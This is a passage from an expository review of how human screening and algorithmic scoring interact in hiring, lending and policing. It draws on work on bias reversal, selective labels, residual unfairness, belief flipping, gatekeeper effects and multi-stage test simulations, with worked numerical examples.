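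The results are all-or-nothing because the algorithm has only group membership as input. With richer records, the rankings would mix the groups, and the gap between the groups' predictions would be smaller for people with strong records. Suppose some applicants' records put their expected productivity at 1 instead of 0, while the hidden part still has a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm then predicts 1.29 for survivors from A and 1.80 for survivors from B, a gap of 0.51. At an expected productivity of 2, the gap is 0.23, because most such people would have cleared either bar.

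### Removing the manager's bias without retraining

Now suppose the company persuades the manager to hold B to the same bar as A. Then 500 people from each group reach the algorithm, averaging 0.80 in both groups. The algorithm still predicts 1.53 for B, so it overrates B's members by 0.73 until the company retrains it. It would give all 400 places to B, although the people who pass the manager's screen are identical across the two groups. This too is a deduction from the model that no one has measured.

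Retraining on all available records would correct the error only slowly. Suppose the company has five years of old records and one year of new ones, with the same number of applicants each year, and knows how everyone the manager passed performed. The new prediction for B would be 1.24, still 0.44 too high. The company would do better to discard the old records, or at least to give the algorithm the standard that applied to each record.

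The same reasoning applies to a manager who favours B. With a bar of −1, B's survivors average only 0.29, and an algorithm trained on them ranks them below A's. Rambachan and Roth point out that an algorithm trained on data from such affirmative action could be biased against the group it was meant to help. In a human-first process the low scores would be accurate, but they would undo much of what the manager intended. If the manager later returned to a common bar of 0, the algorithm would underrate B by 0.51.

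Underrating may last longer than overrating, because a company gets new outcomes only for people it hires. If it overrates B, it hires many members of B and soon has evidence of the mistake. If it underrates B and fills its places from A, it may hire nobody from B and never find out. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* models this kind of loop, in which each version of an algorithm accepts people above a threshold and so determines whose outcomes can be used to train the next version.

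In a human-first process, both the manager and the algorithm filter people. The algorithm's filter distorts the training data less than the manager's as long as it uses only recorded facts, because it treats people with identical records alike. But it can leave whole categories of people with no outcome data.

### A simulation with police records

Rambachan and Roth tested their results on data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police could stop, question and search people on the street. The records cover 2008 to 2013 and contain over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They show whether officers found contraband only if a search took place, so the simulation used only searches. It was also limited to African Americans and non-Hispanic whites.

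They treated age, gender, build, time and place as the recorded facts. The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", was the unobservable. Using half of the searches, they fitted a model that predicted contraband from all of this information and race. In the other half, they pretended that searches below a chosen level of predicted risk had never happened, and they set a lower cutoff for African Americans to simulate more bias. They always kept 50% of the searches and varied the African American share of those from 80% to 95%. They then trained new models without the officer's stated reason, one for each of the three targets, and counted how many African Americans fell in the riskier half of the predictions.

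All three results matched the theory. As the simulated bias grew, fewer African Americans fell in the riskier half when the model predicted contraband among the people searched. More fell in that half when the model predicted the search itself, or when it predicted contraband and people who weren't searched were counted as carrying none.

The simulation is good evidence that the mechanism still operates with ordinary statistical models and realistic data. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice, because the simulated officers followed a rule that matched the theory and their only private information was the reason given on a form. Real officers had already chosen everyone in the data, perhaps for unrecorded reasons. The algorithm also replaces the officer in the simulation, so the results don't cover a process in which both have to agree.

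### Hiding group membership from the algorithm

So far the algorithm has known which group each person belongs to, which laws and company policies often forbid. Rambachan and Roth show that nothing changes if the other recorded facts reveal the group perfectly. If they don't, more bias against B can move the gap between the groups' average predictions in either direction. For example, a stricter bar might mainly remove members of B whose records resemble those of A. The remaining people with such records would then look stronger, which would raise predictions for everyone with similar records, most of whom would belong to A.

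In the worked example, the records contain no information about group membership, so a group-blind algorithm trained on survivors predicts 0.97 for everybody, the average of all 659 people who passed. This overrates A's survivors by about 0.18 and underrates B's by 0.55, because the algorithm can't adjust for the higher bar that B's survivors cleared.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about college admissions. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, an algorithm can correct for this only if it has access to students' race and can learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest. The paper acknowledges that discrimination law is often meant to prevent this use of race.

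### When the outcome itself is biased

Rambachan and Roth assume that the company measures productivity fairly. Many companies would use supervisors' ratings instead. If supervisors in the worked example marked B's employees down by 0.73, an algorithm trained on the ratings would give both groups the same score, and any larger penalty would give B the lower score. The reversal would remain, since a stricter manager would still raise B's scores, but the supervisors' bias would outweigh it.

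Experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) suggest how much biased outcome labels matter. The researchers damaged the training data from seven public datasets in different ways, then tested the resulting models on undamaged data. In one test, the models had to identify high earners. With undamaged training data, the share of high earners they recognised was 8 percentage points lower among women than among men. Removing 80% of the women from the training data left the gap at about 9 points. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners raised it to 21 points, and relabelling 80% raised it to 52.

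This relabelling is close to what happens when a company counts rejected applicants as failures. When the manager turns away a qualified member of B, the company records that person as unqualified. But Ceccon and colleagues chose the people to relabel at random, whereas a manager rejects applicants partly because of their records.

Their results also complicate the case for including group membership in an algorithm's inputs. Relabelling did the most damage in datasets where the other facts predicted group membership well, and little or none where they predicted it poorly. Including group membership helps an algorithm trained on fairly measured outcomes predict that B's survivors are strong, but it also helps one trained on biased outcomes reproduce the bias more precisely.

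### Few records from the group the human rejects

Bias reversal is a result about averages in unlimited data, but a manager who rejects most of B also leaves the algorithm few examples of B to learn from. If the company in the worked example had only 20 outcomes from people who passed, about 15 would come from A and 5 from B. Even with perfect measurement of productivity, the estimated gap of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.25. The algorithm would usually get the direction of the gap right but could easily get its size wrong. Many machine-learning methods also pull estimates based on few cases towards the overall average, which here would lower B's prediction from 1.53 towards 0.97.

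Having few members of a group in the training data may do less harm on its own than people often assume. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, removing even all of the disadvantaged group from the training data changed the gap between groups little in most datasets. When the researchers also relabelled 20% of the group's positive cases, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons with the group left out altogether than with it included, although several of the differences were tiny. But the experiments removed people at random, so they don't show what happens when an algorithm is trained only on the members of B whom a strict manager chose.

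### When the human judges one group less accurately

Rambachan and Roth prove that their results still hold when the human's judgement contains random errors, under a technical condition on how the errors are distributed. A higher bar for B still raises the predictions for B, even if the errors are larger for one group. But the proof covers only the effect of changing the bar, not any disadvantage B may face because the manager judges its members poorly.

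Suppose the manager applies a bar of 1 to both groups and sees A's productivity perfectly, but sees B's with added noise that varies as much as true productivity does. If the manager knows about the noise and discounts impressions of B to account for it, 16% of A and 8% of B pass. Those who pass have an average productivity of 1.53 in A and 1.32 in B. An algorithm trained on their outcomes therefore scores B lower, which further disadvantages the group that already had the lower pass rate. The bias against B does not reverse, even though the developers trained the algorithm only on people who passed and used their true outcomes.

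If the manager instead takes the noisy impressions at face value, 24% of B pass and their average is only 0.92. The algorithm again scores B lower, even though the first stage seemed to favour the group. In both cases the scores are accurate for the people who reach the algorithm. These figures are also deductions, but they give a concrete reason for Rambachan and Roth's warning that other kinds of discrimination may lead to other conclusions. To judge whether to expect bias reversal, an employer has to know why the manager passes fewer people from B, which a difference in pass rates can't show.

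### Why a fairness adjustment can bring the bias back

Rambachan and Roth's data scientist doesn't try to correct for unfairness. Kallus and Zhou study one who does, and they seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that even after developers adjust an algorithm to treat qualified people in both groups equally in the training data, it still disadvantages the group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged, a result they call *residual unfairness*.

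Both results arise because survivors of a harsher screen look stronger. Suppose qualified applicants' scores follow a standard normal distribution in each group, and an earlier decision maker, using the same scores, passed those above 0 in group A and above 1 in group B. The developers want to select 80% of the qualified survivors in each group, so they set the threshold at 0.25 for A and 1.14 for B. These thresholds select 40% of all qualified applicants in A and 13% in B. The ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.32, the same as under the earlier decision maker's screen, whether or not that person continues to screen.

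With one threshold for everyone, the strength of the B members who passed the human screen would have counted in the group's favour. The adjustment instead holds B to a higher standard because those members are strong.

Kallus and Zhou call the underlying condition unequal *benefit of the doubt*. In lending, it means that the bank approved qualified people from A with fairly low scores but required higher scores from equally qualified people in B. They prove that if this made scores higher among B's approved qualified applicants, and lower among A's, than among all qualified applicants, no adjusted rule of the standard type can favour B and at least one must disadvantage it. In practice, a bank usually selects for high scores in both groups. A weaker version of the result covers this case. The adjusted rule still disadvantages B if the bank's selection raised B's scores more than A's, at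 least over the range where the thresholds lie.

They also used New York's stop-and-frisk records, but to design a rule for choosing whom to stop. They adjusted the rule so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. After reweighting the records to match the racial make-up of each police precinct, they estimated that in the city's whole population the rule would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanics.

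The two papers make different assumptions about what the human knew. Most of Kallus and Zhou's interpretation assumes that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded facts, whether someone is in the data is unrelated to their outcome. Rambachan and Roth's result holds only if that assumption fails. A recruiter who has spoken to the applicants is closer to Rambachan and Roth's manager, while one who applies a checklist to the CV is closer to Kallus and Zhou's decision maker.

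Checking fairness only among people who got through can be worse than misleading. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that the equal opportunity gap is then zero by definition, since everyone in the data was accepted. Predicting the missing outcomes, which lenders call reject inference, isn't a complete solution either. They prove that, when the aim is to compare the groups' true qualification rates, the error in the comparison equals the difference between the groups in

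share rejected × average prediction error among the rejected

The group that the human rejects more often therefore needs more accurate predictions, but it has fewer outcomes to learn from. In the worked example, filling in the missing outcomes with the survivors' averages would make B appear 0.73 more productive than A, even though the groups are equal.

### Which algorithm an employer would prefer

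A company may care more about profit than about either kind of bias. In *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, the economist David Jin compares the profits a firm makes on applicants from a disadvantaged group when it uses each of two algorithms. One is trained on the applicants who passed the human screen, and the other predicts the human's decision. A firm that uses the second algorithm treats its score as if it were the applicant's chance of being qualified.

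Jin finds a single level of prejudice at which the algorithm that reverses the bias and the one that inherits it are equally profitable. Below that level, the firm earns more from the first, and above it, from the second. The theorem requires that hiring everyone in the group would lose money. It also relies on an assumption about marginal applicants that Jin couldn't prove in general but found to hold in simulations.

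In those simulations, half of the applicants are qualified, a qualified hire earns the firm 5, and an unqualified one costs it 6. If the past decision maker was so prejudiced that only extraordinary applicants got through, the algorithm trained on those applicants predicts that almost everybody is qualified. The firm then hires everyone and loses 0.5 per applicant on average. The algorithm that imitates the decision maker does better because it rejects everyone and so loses nothing.

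This argument fails in a human-first process. If the prejudiced person still screens the applicants, only extraordinary members of the group reach the algorithm, and the prediction that nearly all of them are qualified is correct. An algorithm that imitated the human would reject the best candidates the firm sees from that group. At least in this model, a company that keeps its human filter has no financial reason to prefer the algorithm that inherits the bias.

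### Learning about the people who were turned away

From the survivors' outcomes alone, a company can estimate the share of qualified applicants only within a wide range. In the earlier example with a stricter bar, the recruiter passed 300 of B's 1,000 applicants, and 240 of those were qualified. If the company knows nothing about the other 700, the qualified share of B could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. For A, with 320 qualified people among 500 survivors, the range is 32% to 82%. The true share was 40% in both groups.

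*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies this kind of reasoning to regulators' question of whether a better algorithm could replace the one in use. In some cases an analyst can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To locate the full trade-off between fairness and accuracy exactly, the analyst must make stronger assumptions: that the human selected on recorded facts alone, and that every type of applicant had some chance of getting through. A telephone interview can violate the first assumption, and a strict minimum requirement violates the second.

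Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, worked around this problem using New York bail court arraignments from 2008 to 2013. The courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release 85% or more of defendants. The researchers compared judges and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They used this to estimate how all defendants would have behaved if released.

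Arnold and colleagues first trained a conventional risk model on released defendants, using 12 facts that didn't include race. Among people with the same true potential for misconduct, it scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white ones. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. The gap came mostly from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants who posed the same risk. When the researchers removed such differences from the inputs, the gap disappeared with little loss of accuracy.

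In these records, selective labels made the algorithm less accurate but did not change the disparity much. That may not hold for hiring, because the judges released 72% of defendants, whereas a recruiter may pass only a quarter of applicants, so human selection could shape the data more. An employer could use the same method if it assigned applications to recruiters at random, but it would have to extrapolate much further to estimate how all its applicants would have performed.

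## How candidates and later evaluators respond to the filter

The examples so far assume that 1,000 people from each group apply however the recruiter treats them. But people who expect a harsh or unreliable screen may not apply, or may not acquire the skills the job requires. A later evaluator may also take into account what the candidates who passed the screen had to overcome. Economists have modelled both responses, mostly in settings without an algorithm.

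### Belief flipping

*Belief Flipping in a Dynamic Model of Statistical Discrimination* (Fryer, 2007) models how an employer who discriminates against a group when hiring may later favour that group's successful applicants when promoting.

Kandil (2015), in *Glass Ceiling and Belief Flipping*, sets out a model in the same spirit, which also allows for workers who quit. The moves are:

1. Each worker faces a personal cost of becoming qualified for the job and decides whether to pay it.
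2. The employer sees the worker's group and a noisy signal of ability, and hires anyone whose signal clears a bar. The bar is higher for a group that the employer expects to contain fewer qualified people.
3. The employer finds out which of the new workers are qualified. Those workers decide whether to invest again, this time to qualify for promotion.
4. The employer sees a new noisy signal and decides whom to promote, again with a bar that depends on beliefs about the group.

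A higher hiring bar makes investing in qualifications less worthwhile, so only people with low costs still do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that investing is worthwhile for members of A with costs up to 60 but only up to 30 for members of B, who face the higher bar. Of 1,000 people in each group, 600 in A and 300 in B become qualified. If qualifying for promotion costs each person the same amount again and is worthwhile up to a cost of 20, 200 people in each group will invest, which is a third of A's qualified workers and two-thirds of B's. The employer was more pessimistic about B when hiring but now has good reason to be more optimistic, so it sets a lower promotion bar for B.

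In this example, beliefs flip if the ratio of the promotion cost limit to the hiring cost limit is higher for B than for A. If B's members expect the promotion standard to be harsh too, and invest only at costs up to 10, a third of B's qualified workers will be ready for promotion, the same share as in A, and beliefs don't flip. Beliefs also don't flip if a person's costs of preparing for the job and for promotion are unrelated, because people who qualified for the job at low cost then have no advantage at promotion.

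Fryer concludes that the effect on workers' welfare is unclear and that some may be better off because of the discrimination. Suppose a job is worth 1 to a worker and a promotion adds 2. A member of B who can easily invest in skills, with a 60% chance of getting the job and then a 90% chance of promotion, can expect 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.68. On A's terms, with chances of 80% and 50%, the same person could expect 1.60. But a qualified member of B who doesn't want to invest in promotion can expect 0.6 instead of 0.8, and people whom the higher bar discouraged from qualifying also lose. The group as a whole gains only if promotions are valuable enough, and enough members can win them, to outweigh these losses.

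Kandil compares the theory with a 2006 survey of the Egyptian labour market. In the sample, 19% of women and 55% of men had wage jobs, and 50% of those women and 34% of those men had been promoted. The stage ratios of women to men are therefore 0.35 for wage employment and 1.45 for promotion, and the cumulative ratio is 0.51. Many women without jobs may never have looked for one, so the 0.35 doesn't measure employers' standards alone. Kandil also estimates a fuller model that accounts for education, expected childbearing and selection into work. In that model, women who overcame the barriers to hiring were as likely to be promoted as similar men. This is evidence that the disadvantage disappears after hiring, but not that employers then favour women.

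### When later evaluators favour the survivors

Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, ran a field experiment on an online mathematics forum, posting original questions from accounts with male or female usernames. Half of the questions came from new accounts. The other half came from accounts that the researchers had built up to a reputation in the forum's top quarter before randomly reassigning the gender of the username. Among new accounts, questions from female usernames received fewer positive votes than those from male usernames, but among high-reputation accounts they received more.

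A calculation shows when this can happen. Suppose an evaluator uses the earlier formula for statistical discrimination, with equal weight on the signal and the group average, and believes that men average 60 and women 50. A man with a signal of 70 and a woman with a signal of 80 then both get a score of 65. A later evaluator who sees only the scores and holds the same beliefs concludes that the two people are equally good. But a later evaluator who believes that both groups average 60, and knows that the earlier one was biased, can work out the original signals and estimates the man at 65 and the woman at 70.

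Bohren and colleagues prove a more general version, in which luck also affects each piece of work. If all evaluators share beliefs and know that they do, the gap between men and women with similar records shrinks but never reverses. It can reverse if some evaluators are biased and others know about the bias. In Kandil's model, the employer can change from pessimism to optimism without any such disagreement. This is because workers choose whether to become qualified, whereas Bohren and colleagues treat ability as fixed.

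Bohren and colleagues point out that a reversal does not make up for the earlier discrimination, and that able women may have dropped out before they could benefit.

### What an algorithm would need

The later evaluator in these models is a person who reasons about what happened at the first stage. A scoring tool from an outside vendor has no information about the recruiter, so it gives identical records the same score even if the recruiter held one applicant to a higher standard.

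An algorithm would need two kinds of data to favour B's survivors as Fryer's employer does: each person's group membership, or other facts that reveal it, and outcomes for people who had passed the same screen. It could then learn that B's survivors are strong, which is how bias reversal arises. A person can adjust as soon as they hear that the recruiter is harsh on B, though they may misjudge how harsh, while an algorithm has to wait until enough survivors have been in the job long enough to have outcomes.

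Those outcomes may never arrive, because a company that underrates a group may stop hiring from it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) shows that even unprejudiced firms can keep underrating a minority in this way if the data on past hires happen to make it look weaker than it is.

### How a filter attracts weaker applicants

*The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023) examines the earlier decision of whether to apply when a gatekeeper screens applicants before they take a costly test. The paper focuses mainly on automated gatekeepers, which are taking over a role that human resources staff often filled. But the mechanism doesn't depend on who does the filtering, so it also applies to a recruiter who decides which applicants will take an algorithm-scored assessment.

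In the model, a candidate is either suited to the job or not, and nobody knows which. The candidate has a private impression of their own suitability and decides whether to apply. The gatekeeper then receives a signal that is correct with probability *q*, and lets the applicant through only if the signal is favourable. An applicant who gets through pays a cost γ to take the test, for example in travel and preparation. Suited applicants always pass it, and unsuited ones pass with probability φ. Getting the job is worth 1 to a suited person and α to an unsuited one. Candidates apply if

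their own odds of being suited ≥ (γ − αφ) / (1 − γ) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

The first fraction compares what an unsuited person loses on average by taking the test with what a suited person gains. The second fraction shrinks as the gatekeeper becomes more accurate. An accurate gatekeeper stops most unsuited people before they take the test, so people who doubt their suitability have less to lose by applying.

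In Koren's numerical example, γ is 0.4, φ is 0.6 and α is 0.5. If half of all candidates are suited, the results are as follows.

| | No gatekeeper | Gatekeeper correct 60% of the time | Gatekeeper correct 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate of their own suitability at which people apply | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| Suited people who apply | 98% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Unsuited people who apply | 73% | 81% | 92% |
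| Base rate in the applicant pool | 57% | 55% | 52% |
| Accuracy of the whole process | 77% | 70% | 84% |

Accuracy here is the share of all candidates who are suited and hired or unsuited and not hired. In this example, a gatekeeper who is correct 60% of the time lowers accuracy, and a gatekeeper has to be correct about 70% of the time to raise it. Most of the drop comes from rejecting suited people. If the 60% gatekeeper had faced the same applicants as a firm without one, accuracy would still have fallen to 71%, so the weaker applicants account for less than one percentage point of the drop.

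Koren proves that a sufficiently accurate gatekeeper always helps. A gatekeeper who is little better than a coin toss lowers accuracy if most of the people the firm would otherwise have hired are suited, because it rejects more good hires than bad ones, but raises accuracy if most are unsuited. Accuracy is a poor guide in the second case, though. If only 10% of candidates are suited, a coin-toss gatekeeper raises accuracy from 88% to 89%, but a firm that rejected everybody would reach 90%.

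The gatekeeper can also discourage weaker applicants by sometimes letting people through regardless of the signal, which makes applying riskier for people who doubt their suitability. Koren shows that the gatekeeper benefits from this if a large enough share of candidates are suited. The firm also learns how people with unfavourable signals do on the test, which it would otherwise never see.

### Groups that the gatekeeper judges less accurately

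The table also covers a gatekeeper who is correct 80% of the time about one group and 60% about another. Members of the first group apply if they think there is at least a 4% chance that they are suited, while members of the second need at least a 10% chance.

Competition can widen the difference. In another version of the model, Alice and Bob compete for one job. They are equally likely to be suited to it and have equally good information about their own suitability, but the gatekeeper judges Bob more accurately. The test now reveals perfectly who is suited, and the firm prefers a suited person and chooses at random between equals. Alice may hold back from applying because the gatekeeper gives her little protection against paying for a test in vain, and because Bob applies readily and is probably suited if he gets past the gatekeeper.

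In Koren's numerical example, when the gatekeeper is correct 75% of the time about both candidates, Alice applies if she thinks there is at least a 5% chance that she is suited. If the gatekeeper is always correct about Bob but still correct only 75% of the time about Alice, that threshold rises to 18%. Koren proves that greater accuracy about Bob discourages Alice, provided Bob is sufficiently likely to be suited.

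Koren then tries two forms of affirmative action. In the first, the firm breaks ties in Alice's favour, hiring her with a probability of 75% instead of 50% if both candidates take the test and are equally suited. In the second, it hires her with a probability of 75% whenever both get past the gatekeeper, whatever the test result. Both policies make the firm more likely to hire Alice, including when she is suited. The second makes the firm less likely to hire a suited person because it ignores the test result. The tie-break hardly changes that probability and makes the firm more likely to hire the best available candidate. It also encourages Alice to apply. If the gatekeeper is always correct about Bob, the chance she needs to see before applying falls from 18% to 11%.

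Koren expects the difference in accuracy to grow over time if people like Alice stay away. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, model a similar loop, in which a firm judges a group more accurately the more of its members it has recently hired. Each group ends up with either a stable positive hiring rate or a rate of zero, depending on how accurately the firm judged it at the start. A small initial difference in accuracy can therefore lead to very different hiring rates for two equally skilled groups. Smaller groups are at a disadvantage because they supply fewer hires to learn from. In this model, a short but drastic intervention can succeed where a mild one lasting years fails, because the firm's accuracy has to reach a certain level before hiring sustains itself.

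### Fewer applicants and stronger survivors

Fryer's model predicts that members of a disadvantaged group who pass the first screen may be strong, and Koren's predicts that few members will apply. Both can be true, but different kinds of unfairness cause them. In Kandil's version of belief flipping, people invest in becoming qualified before the employer screens them, so a higher bar discourages them. In Koren's model, applying is free and people pay only if they get through, so a gatekeeper who can't tell suited people from unsuited ones discourages them.

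In the earlier example of the two recruiters, with Koren's costs, members of A would apply if they thought they had at least a 6% chance of being qualified. For members of B, the threshold would be 3% under the stricter bar and 12% under the less accurate judgement. The stricter bar therefore makes members of B more likely to apply when they doubt they are qualified, because it rarely lets unqualified people through to the costly test. But if applying itself took a day of unpaid work, the stricter bar could discourage them.

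Koren also suggests that groups the gatekeeper judges less accurately should perform better once hired, since their members apply more selectively. This doesn't follow from the model. With the numbers in the table, 75% of hires are suited if the gatekeeper is correct 60% of the time, compared with 88% if the gatekeeper is correct 80% of the time. The applicants are slightly stronger in the first case, but the gatekeeper's extra mistakes outweigh this. An employer who saw such a group underperform might wrongly conclude that the gatekeeper had been too lenient with it.

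If people stay away, even a complete record of applicants can miss part of the disparity. Suppose the stricter bar deters a quarter of B's 1,000 potential applicants, with qualified and unqualified people equally likely to be deterred. The recruiter then passes 225 people from B instead of 300, and the tool selects 171 instead of 228. The base rate among B's survivors stays at 80%, the tool's stage ratio at 1.17, and the cumulative ratio among applicants at 0.70. But the cumulative ratio among all potential applicants falls from 0.70 to 0.53.

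## Simulations of selection in several stages

Since at least the 1990s, personnel psychologists have calculated how groups of applicants fare in a series of tests. The stages in this section's studies are written tests, questionnaires and interviews with numerical ratings, and none uses an algorithmic scorer. But the calculations require only the gap between the groups' average scores at each stage, the correlations between scores from different stages, and the share of people who pass each stage. They therefore apply to any stage that produces a score, including a recruiter's rating or an algorithm's ranking. Unlike the model in the stop-and-frisk simulation, the tests are not trained on earlier decisions, so these studies cover only the filter's effect on who gets scored.

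### How screening hides a difference on the next test

A common cutoff on one test usually shrinks the group gap on a second, correlated test, because those who pass from the lower-scoring group come from further up their own group's distribution. Measuring the second test's gap only among people who passed the first therefore underestimates the gap in the full applicant pool. In a 2001 simulation that De Corte and colleagues later extended, the underestimate was 30–70% when the first test passed few people, had a large group difference and correlated above 0.30 with the second.

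An invented example shows how much each condition matters. Suppose Black applicants average 1.0 standard deviation below white applicants on the first test and 0.5 below on the second, the tests correlate at 0.3 within each group, and 31% of white applicants pass the first test. The formulas for the scores of applicants who pass the first test give the results below, with one condition changed at a time.

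| | Standardized difference on the second test among survivors |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.27 |
| 84% of white applicants pass the first test instead of 31% | 0.35 |
| The tests correlate at 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 0.42 |
| The first test's difference is 0.2 instead of 1.0 | 0.47 |

To pass the first test, Black candidates must score further above their own group's average, by an amount equal to the group difference on that test. A stricter cutoff brings the average difference between survivors' positions within their own groups closer to that amount, and the correlation between the tests determines how much of it carries over to the second test. The gap in average scores on the second test can't shrink by more than the correlation times the first test's difference, which is 0.3 here, however strict the cutoff.

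Bobko and Roth (2013) warn that published Black–white differences on selection tests are subject to many of the same biases as estimates of how well the tests predict performance. Similarly, a vendor that measures the group difference in its algorithm's scores on one client's screened pool may report a smaller gap than a client with a more lenient recruiter would see.

### Three stages from start to finish

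De Corte and colleagues worked through an example in which 70% of applicants are white, 20% are Black and 10% are Asian. The employer first uses biodata, a questionnaire about applicants' background and experience, and keeps the top 60%. It then combines a cognitive ability test with a measure of conscientiousness and keeps half of those who remain. Finally, it gives a structured interview and hires a third of the remainder, which is 10% of all applicants. In the table, a negative difference means that Black applicants score lower on average than white applicants.

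| | All applicants | After biodata | After the combined tests | After the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in biodata | −0.33 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Difference in cognitive ability | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.49 | −0.52 |
| Difference in conscientiousness | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Difference in interview score | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Stage ratio, Black to white | | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
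| Cumulative ratio, Black to white | | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The difference in cognitive ability hardly changes at the biodata stage, because cognitive ability correlates only weakly with biodata (0.19). It halves once the employer selects on the cognitive test. The small difference in conscientiousness almost disappears at the biodata stage, because conscientiousness and biodata correlate at 0.51. At the second stage, where the employer adds the cognitive and conscientiousness scores, Black applicants gain a clear lead in conscientiousness. Applicants with lower cognitive scores can pass only if they have higher conscientiousness scores, and more of the Black applicants who pass do so this way. A tool that measured only conscientiousness at the third stage would seem to favour Black applicants, even though they had slightly lower conscientiousness scores at the start.

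The interview has a stage ratio of 0.93, but the cumulative ratio for the whole process is 0.32. With 1,000 applicants, about 101 of the 200 Black applicants pass the first stage, 24 pass the second and 8 get the job. Of the 700 white applicants, about 444 pass the first stage, 242 pass the second and 83 get the job. Most of the disparity comes from the second stage, and the 24 Black and 242 white applicants who reach the interview have similar chances of being hired.

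The earlier stages also make the interview look more even-handed. If the employer had interviewed all the applicants and selected a third, the difference of 0.23 in the applicant pool would have produced a stage ratio of about 0.77.

For Asian applicants, the stage ratios are 0.86, 1.14 and 0.85. The second stage reduces the disparity, bringing the cumulative ratio to 0.98, and the interview then widens it again, lowering the cumulative ratio to 0.83. Selection can therefore end with a moderate disparity even when a middle stage almost removes the earlier one.

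### Which test should come first

De Corte and colleagues found that an employer can hire more people from a lower-scoring group by giving the test with the largest group difference first rather than last, even though more people then have to take it. They compared a cognitive test and a structured interview that predict performance of job tasks equally well but have group differences of 1.00 and 0.23. The employer has 1,000 applicants, 20% of them Black, and hires 200 by passing about 45% at each stage. The cumulative ratio is 0.310 with the cognitive test first and 0.265 with the interview first. The people hired are almost equally good either way, but starting with the test costs about $80,000 and starting with the interview about $116,000, because each interview costs $100 and each test $35.

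De Corte and colleagues attribute the result to how much the first stage reduces the group gap at the second. Screening first on the cognitive test shrinks the gap in interview scores a lot, but screening first on the interview barely changes the gap in cognitive scores.

The cutoffs also explain why the order matters. The employer passes a fixed share of people at each stage, and those who pass the first stage score above average on the second, which raises the second cutoff. If the employer instead fixed both cutoffs in advance, the order wouldn't affect who is hired, because applicants must clear both. In this example, the cutoff on the cognitive test is about 0.24 standard deviations higher when the test comes second than when it comes first. The interview cutoff is about 0.22 standard deviations higher when the interview comes second. The higher cutoff on the cognitive test hurts Black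 applicants more because the groups differ more on that test.

This also explains why the result depends on the correlation between the tests. If they are uncorrelated, passing one is almost no help in predicting performance on the other, and the cutoffs barely change. De Corte and colleagues found that when the tests are uncorrelated and both stages are equally strict, giving the cognitive test first no longer has an advantage.

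How strict each test is can matter more than the order of the tests. If the cognitive test comes first and passes 33%, and the interview then passes 67%, the cumulative ratio is 0.251. If the interview comes first and passes 33%, and the cognitive test then passes 67%, the ratio is 0.332. This comparison changes both the order and which test has the stricter cutoff, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

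The same reasoning applies to human-first screening. Suppose a recruiter's ratings differ less between groups than a tool's scores, the two are positively correlated, and the company passes the same share of people at each stage. Putting the recruiter first would then leave the lower-scoring group with a smaller cumulative ratio than putting the tool first. If the company instead uses fixed passing scores, the order makes no difference, as long as the recruiter doesn't see the tool's scores. No study has tested this deduction with a recruiter and an algorithm.

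Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, found a similar order effect. They put cognitive ability and biodata in one stage and the interview and conscientiousness in another, with half the candidates passing each stage. The cumulative ratio was 0.45 when the pair with larger group differences came first and 0.39 when it came second, and the quality of the people hired was almost the same. This supports the finding for a different set of tests, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same method and assumptions.

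Simulations of a wider range of strategies have not produced a general rule for designing such processes. Sackett and Roth (1996), in *Multi-stage selection strategies*, simulated 14 ways of using two tests that differed in the size of their score gaps between groups. For example, an employer could add the scores together, or screen on one test and then select on the other. The best choice depended on how much the employer valued performance and minority hiring, and on how strict each stage was. Finch, Edwards and Wallace (2009), in *Multistage Selection Strategies*, modelled 43 strategies. Hiring more minority applicants often meant lower expected performance, but the loss was much smaller under some strategies than others.

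### When the first rating is slightly biased

The group differences in these simulations mostly come from tests, but a recruiter's bias has the same arithmetic effect. If a recruiter marks every member of group B down by 0.1 standard deviations, that creates a standardized difference of 0.1 between otherwise equal groups.

In *Bias in context*, Hardy, Tey and colleagues (2022) estimated how biased evaluations affect hiring across a wide range of scenarios and concluded that small biases have big consequences. A table by Sackett, De Corte and Lievens that relates differences in average scores to pass rates helps explain why. If half of the reference group passes, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations makes the lower-scoring group's pass rate 0.92 times the reference group's. If only 10% of the reference group passes, the ratio is 0.84. With a difference of 0.2, the ratios are 0.84 and 0.69.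 A bias too small to notice in any one applicant's rating can therefore cause a clear disparity when few people pass, as is common in the first stage of hiring.

These ratios are averages, and the ratio in a single round of hiring can differ a lot from them. In the chapter's example, an employer selects 30 people from 300 applicants, including 60 from a minority group. Even with no difference between the groups' scores, the ratio falls below 0.80 in 24% of rounds by chance.

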